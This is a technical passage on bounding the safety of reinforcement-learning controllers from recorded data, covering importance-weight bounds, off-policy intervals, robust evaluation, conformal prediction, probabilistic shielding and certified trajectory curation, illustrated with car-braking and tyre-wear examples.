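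Total variation also counts differences that don't affect safety. If a car's position after each step has Gaussian noise, and worn tyres shift its mean by a tenth of the noise's standard deviation, d is 0.04. After 100 steps the bound allows a gap of 0.98, even if the car never comes near the edge of its lane.

For rare events the relative error usually matters more than the absolute one, as Atar, Chowdhary and Dupuis (2013), in *Robust bounds on risk-sensitive functionals via Rényi divergence*, point out. Their inequality limits the online failure probability using a power α > 1 of the importance weight w:

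p_on(failure) ≤ p_off(failure)^((α−1)/α) · E[w^α]^(1/α)

With α = 2, this contains the mean squared weight. If that is 1.09, a recorded failure probability of 1 in 10,000 gives a limit of about 1 in 100, which is no better than the earlier limit. With α = 10, if the tenth power of the weight averages 2, the limit is 2.7 in 10,000. *Distributional Robustness and Uncertainty Quantification for Rare Events* (2019) uses the same family of divergences to define sets of plausible models for rare events.

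This bound requires a much stronger assumption, a limit on the average tenth power of the weights. That average depends almost entirely on the trajectories with the largest weights, which the records may not contain, so the engineer has to justify the limit from knowledge of the system. With a support gap, the right-hand side is infinite.

### Intervals where the records have no coverage

When the recorded policy never took some action that the new policy might take, the data can only narrow the new policy's value to a range. Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, narrow that range further for single decisions by assuming that outcomes change smoothly. They use ordinary reweighting to estimate the part of the value that comes from actions the data cover, and they bound the rest.

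Suppose drivers never brake gently above 50 km/h, and gentle stops at 50 km/h are safe with probability 0.95. If that probability changes by at most 0.01 per km/h, a gentle stop at 60 km/h is safe with probability at least 0.85. A new controller makes 20% of its gentle stops at 60 km/h, and the other 80% are safe with probability 0.96. The overall probability that its gentle stops are safe is then between 0.938 and 0.968. Without the smoothness assumption, the lower bound would be 0.768.

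For each uncovered point, the general calculation takes the highest of the lower limits implied by the covered points. Khan and colleagues prove that these intervals converge to the narrowest ones that the assumption permits. With enough data, an interval widened by any fixed margin, however small, contains the true value with probability close to 1. This requires an outcome model that is consistent in the covered region and a correct limit L on how fast the expected outcome can change. The data can show that L is too small in the covered region but can't confirm that it is large enough elsewhere.

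The method was tested on a yeast classification data set, where an action is a guess at one of four classes. The recorded policy never guessed a class whose probability under a fitted model was below 0.05.

| Limit on the rate of change | Intervals containing the true value, 1,000 records | 10,000 records |
|---|---|---|
| L = 2 | 60% | 10% |
| L = 3 | 65% | 97% |
| L = 5 | 71% | 98% |
| No smoothness limit | 75% | 99% |

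At L = 2, larger samples were usually inconsistent with the assumption, so there was no interval to report. The figures for 1,000 records are low because the intervals account for missing information but not sampling error. The intervals also converge too slowly for standard confidence intervals to be used.

To bound the error for a whole episode, an analyst would need such an interval at every uncovered step. In the braking example, the probability that ten independent stops would all be safe is between 0.53 and 0.72.

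### Truncation when the overlap is thin

In their survey of trajectory ratios, Chen and colleagues warn against confusing missing coverage, where some transitions never appear in the data, with thin coverage, where every transition appears but some are rare. Truncating weights can't recover missing transitions, and reporting a range when coverage is only thin discards information.

Thin coverage is common where the state has no upper limit. If a new policy lets more cars arrive at a junction, the ratio of how often the new and old policies produce a queue of a given length can keep growing as the queue gets longer. *Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes under Weak Distributional Overlap* (Mehrabi and Wager, 2024) addresses this with a truncated doubly robust estimator. The estimator takes a learned value function's prediction and adds the average of the function's one-step errors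 on the records, with each error weighted by the policy ratio and a capped visit ratio. If the prediction is 0.90 and the weighted errors average −0.08, the estimate is 0.82.

The uncapped estimate is right on average if either the value function or the visit ratio is correct. A correct value function is still enough after capping, because its errors average zero under any weights. Capping therefore does much less harm here than when it applies directly to failed trajectories.

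The cap rises with the number of recorded steps T. If the visit ratio has a finite mean square, the mean squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/T, as it would with good coverage. With heavier tails, it shrinks more slowly. For example, if the probability that the ratio exceeds r falls like r^(−1.5), a thousand times more data reduces the typical error by a factor of 10 instead of 32. Mehrabi and Wager show that no estimator can converge at a faster rate across a class of problems defined by how quickly the system forgets its starting state.

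These rates hold only if the behaviour policy is known, the policy ratio is bounded, the estimates of the value function and visit ratio are sufficiently accurate, and the dynamics do not change. They apply to discounted or long-run average reward.

### Evaluating against the worst plausible model

Distributionally robust evaluation drops the assumption of fixed dynamics. At each step of the recursion, it uses the worst model from a set of plausible transition models. In the two-state system, allowing a total variation of 0.01 around the recorded model raises the worst-case failure probability per step to 0.02, so the worst-case probability of staying safe for ten steps is 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.817. This happens to be the true online value. Subtracting the general bound from the recorded value gives 0.809.

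The same set also covers the burst tyres that no importance weight could represent. Moving 0.01 of the probability from working to bursting changes the distribution by 0.01 in total variation, whether or not the records contain a burst. The result is a lower bound on safety whenever the online model lies in the set.

Many robust methods choose the set of models to cover sampling error, not a later change in conditions. In *Towards Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kuhn and Sutter (2025) use all models within a chosen distance ρ of the recorded transition frequencies, measured by relative entropy. The probability that the true average reward falls below their estimate shrinks exponentially with the length of the record, at rate ρ. Among estimators that achieve this rate, theirs is the least cautious. It needs only one long trajectory and no knowledge of the behaviour policy. But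 the guarantee applies to the system that produced the trajectory, and the set covers a later change only if ρ happens to be large enough. The time their method takes to compute the worst case also grows exponentially with the number of states and actions.

*Dual-Robust Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning Against Dynamics Shifts* addresses changes after training. In its motivating experiment, a one-legged robot trained with the filtering method IGDF lost 40.9% of its return under a moderate change to its joint movement at test time, and 72.4% under a larger one. The losses grew when training used only a tenth of the target data.

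The paper's remedy replaces the value of each next state in the source data with the lowest value in a neighbourhood around that state. It measures the change from source to target by Wasserstein distance, the average distance that probability must move, so a slight shift in a car's position counts as a small change. The paper states a lower bound on return for changes below a threshold, provided the neighbourhoods are wide enough to include the target's next states.

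This bound has a flaw that matters for safety, because the paper treats an average movement of ε as equivalent to moving every outcome by at most ε. Suppose a car is one metre from a cliff and ε is 0.1 metres. Moving every outcome by 0.1 metres leaves the car safe, but moving a tenth of the outcomes by one metre has the same average and sends the car over the edge 10% of the time. The guarantee holds if ε limits every outcome's movement, but that condition excludes rare, large changes such as a burst tyre.

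### Weighted conformal prediction

Conformal prediction bounds the outcome of the next episode instead of estimating an average. For example, 99 recorded episodes give 99 values for the car's largest distance from the lane centre. If the next episode comes from the same conditions, its distance is equally likely to have any rank among the 100. It is therefore no larger than the 90th smallest recorded distance with probability at least 0.9. This guarantee holds for any sample size and needs no model of the car.

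To handle changed conditions, the weighted version gives each record a share of probability proportional to its importance weight. The new episode also gets a share, placed at an infinite distance because its outcome is unknown. The limit is the distance at which the accumulated shares reach 0.9. If all the records have a weight of 1 and the new episode's weight is above 11, the new episode's share exceeds 10% and the limit is infinite. An infinite limit is correct when the records hardly resemble the new conditions.

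The guarantee requires exact weights and no support gap. With estimated weights that average 1, the coverage can fall short by up to half their average absolute error. The method is simplest when only the starting conditions differ, because the new episode's weight is then known in advance. After a change of policy or dynamics, the weight depends on events that haven't happened yet, and the calculation must consider each possible outcome. The 90% is an average over possible sets of records and new episodes, so the actual coverage can be below 90% on bends and above it on straight roads.

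### Robust probabilistic shielding

A shield blocks actions that are too likely to end in a violation. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, build one from records:

1. Estimate each transition probability from counts and put an interval around it.
2. Calculate the probability of reaching a target without a violation, using the worst transition probabilities within the intervals and the safest available actions.
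3. Block every action whose worst-case violation probability is above a limit θ.

The intervals come from Hoeffding's inequality. In a system with 100 possible transitions, an action recorded 1,000 times in a state has a margin of 0.06 at an overall confidence of 90%. Reducing the margin to 0.01 takes 38,000 such records, so the method is better suited to limits like 20% than to crash rates, which are much lower.

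The engineer must also know which transitions are possible, though not how likely they are. A transition listed as possible gets a probability interval above zero even if it never appears in the records. A transition the engineer leaves out gets a probability of exactly zero, and if it can in fact happen, the guarantee no longer applies. In the tyre example, the guarantee therefore requires the engineer to have included bursts beforehand.

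With 90% confidence, every action that passes the shield has a true violation probability of at most θ if the controller acts as safely as possible afterwards. This doesn't limit the total risk over a trajectory to θ, because the shield ignores risks already taken. Suppose θ is 0.2, and at each step the controller can either finish safely or take a 10% risk and continue. The risky action always passes, but a controller that takes it ten times stays safe with probability 0.35. Jing and Nakahira's certificate would rule this out if the reference policy always finished safely.

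Galesloot and colleagues added the shield to methods that improve on the recorded policy only where data are plentiful. They tested it on four problems: randomly generated decision processes, a boat near a waterfall, a frozen lake with holes, and a small Pacman maze with about 118,000 states. They set θ to 0.01 for Pacman and 0.2 for the others, and repeated each experiment 1,000 times.

Shielded methods generally earned more reward than unshielded ones with small data sets and about the same with large ones. In Pacman, the worst 1% of shielded runs did better than the average unshielded run at every data size. On the frozen lake, small data sets produced controllers that avoided the holes but never reached the goal.

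The evidence on safety is indirect, because the experiments report return. Violations carry a negative reward, so a negative return shows that violations occur, but a positive one doesn't rule them out. The theorem assumes that every state has an action within the limit. When a state had none, the implementation allowed the actions closest to the limit.

### Certified safety curation

In *Certified Safety Curation*, Haroon and Fleming (2026) select whole trajectories and train a controller to imitate them. They argue that giving each transition its own weight breaks up sequences of actions that are safe only as a whole.

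Their corridor example shows how imitating mixed data can fail over many steps. A trajectory has T steps, with a safe and a risky action at each, and the state records only the step number. A fifth of the trajectories come from an expert who always acts safely. The rest take the safe action 70% of the time, so the overall share of safe actions is 0.2 + 0.8 · 0.7 = 0.76. A controller that imitates all the data independently takes the safe action with probability 0.76 at each step, so it completes ten steps safely with probability 0.76¹⁰ ≈ 0.06.

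If safe actions get W times the weight of risky ones, the imitator's probability of acting safely at each step becomes 0.76W / (0.76W + 0.24).

| Steps | W needed to complete the corridor safely 90% of the time | Probability of completing it safely with W = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 0.85 |
| 100 | 300 | 0.21 |
| 1,000 | 3,000 | 0.0000002 |

The required weight grows in proportion to the horizon, so any fixed cap on it fails once the horizon is long enough. Imitating only the trajectories with no risky action gives a perfectly safe controller at any horizon, provided the data contain at least one such trajectory.

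The construction rules out capped, positive weights, but a learner that could identify every risky action could give each one a weight of zero and solve the corridor one transition at a time. In the benchmark experiments, however, the usual exponential weights failed even with exact costs for each step. On HalfCheetah and Ant, two simulated walking robots, the resulting controllers had costs of 235 and 169 against a budget of 20.

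Selection can work poorly when outcomes depend on chance, which they do not in the corridor example. In the earlier braking example, 4,800 gentle and 4,550 hard stops were safe. A controller that imitated only those stops would brake gently 51% of the time and stop safely with probability 0.873, slightly worse than the 0.875 from choosing at random.

Haroon and Fleming train a network on comparisons of which of two short clips is safer, then score each trajectory by averaging the network's output over it. They label 200 randomly drawn trajectories as over or within their cost budget. They then use a statistical test to certify that at most 25% of the selected trajectories are unsafe, starting with the top 15% of scores and lowering the threshold until the test fails. The top 15% contains about 30 of the labelled trajectories, and at most four of those can be unsafe for the test to pass. If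 this first test fails, the method issues no certificate.

The probability of certifying a selection that is more than 25% unsafe is at most 10%. In 2,000 repeated draws per setting, the highest rate of such certifications was 7.8%. For Ant, fewer than 1% of draws produced a certificate, but all of those certificates were wrong, so the bound doesn't mean that 90% of certificates are correct.

The imitating controllers kept their average cost within budget on twelve of fifteen robot tasks, but the method certified the training data for only four. Imitating all the data met the budget on two tasks. Selecting data with a label on every trajectory met it on twelve, and selecting with a classifier trained on only the 200 labels met it on eleven. CDT, which uses a cost for every transition, met it on five. When retrained on certified selections, CDT stayed within budget in all 36 runs on the four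 certified tasks.

The certificate describes only the training data, so a controller trained on that data can still be unsafe. On Swimmer, an uncertified task, only 14.5% of the selected trajectories were unsafe, yet the controller's cost was 59 against a budget of 20. Across the fifteen tasks, Haroon and Fleming reported a 22% probability of exceeding the budget in an episode. When they lowered the permitted share of unsafe trajectories from 25% to 5%, the method certified none of the tasks.

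### When the dynamics change after recording

Neither the shield's guarantee nor the curation certificate covers a transition model that changes after the data were collected. The two-state system shows how far off the shield's result can be. With 10,000 records, the interval for the failure probability extends to 0.0144, which gives a worst-case safe probability of 0.865 over ten steps, but the online value is 0.817. Ten times as much data would raise the calculated worst case to 0.892, because the interval narrows around the old dynamics.

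An engineer who knows from tyre tests that wear adds at most 0.01 to the failure probability can widen the interval by that amount. The intervals then contain the online model, so the theorem applies again and the worst case, 0.781, is a valid lower bound. The engineer can't estimate the extra 0.01 from the old records.

The curation certificate remains true after such a change, since it describes a fixed set of trajectories and their recorded outcomes, but it stops being useful. A trajectory that ended safely on new tyres keeps its safe label, even if the same steering would now put the car in a ditch. Haroon and Fleming also tested the method on five new tasks, but they reran all of it on data from each task, so those tests don't address this problem.

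We could bound the controller's failure probability with labels from the changed system, but collecting them requires running the controller on the road. If it completed 200 independent online episodes without a violation, its failure probability would be below 1.5% with 95% confidence, regardless of what had happened to the tyres beforehand.
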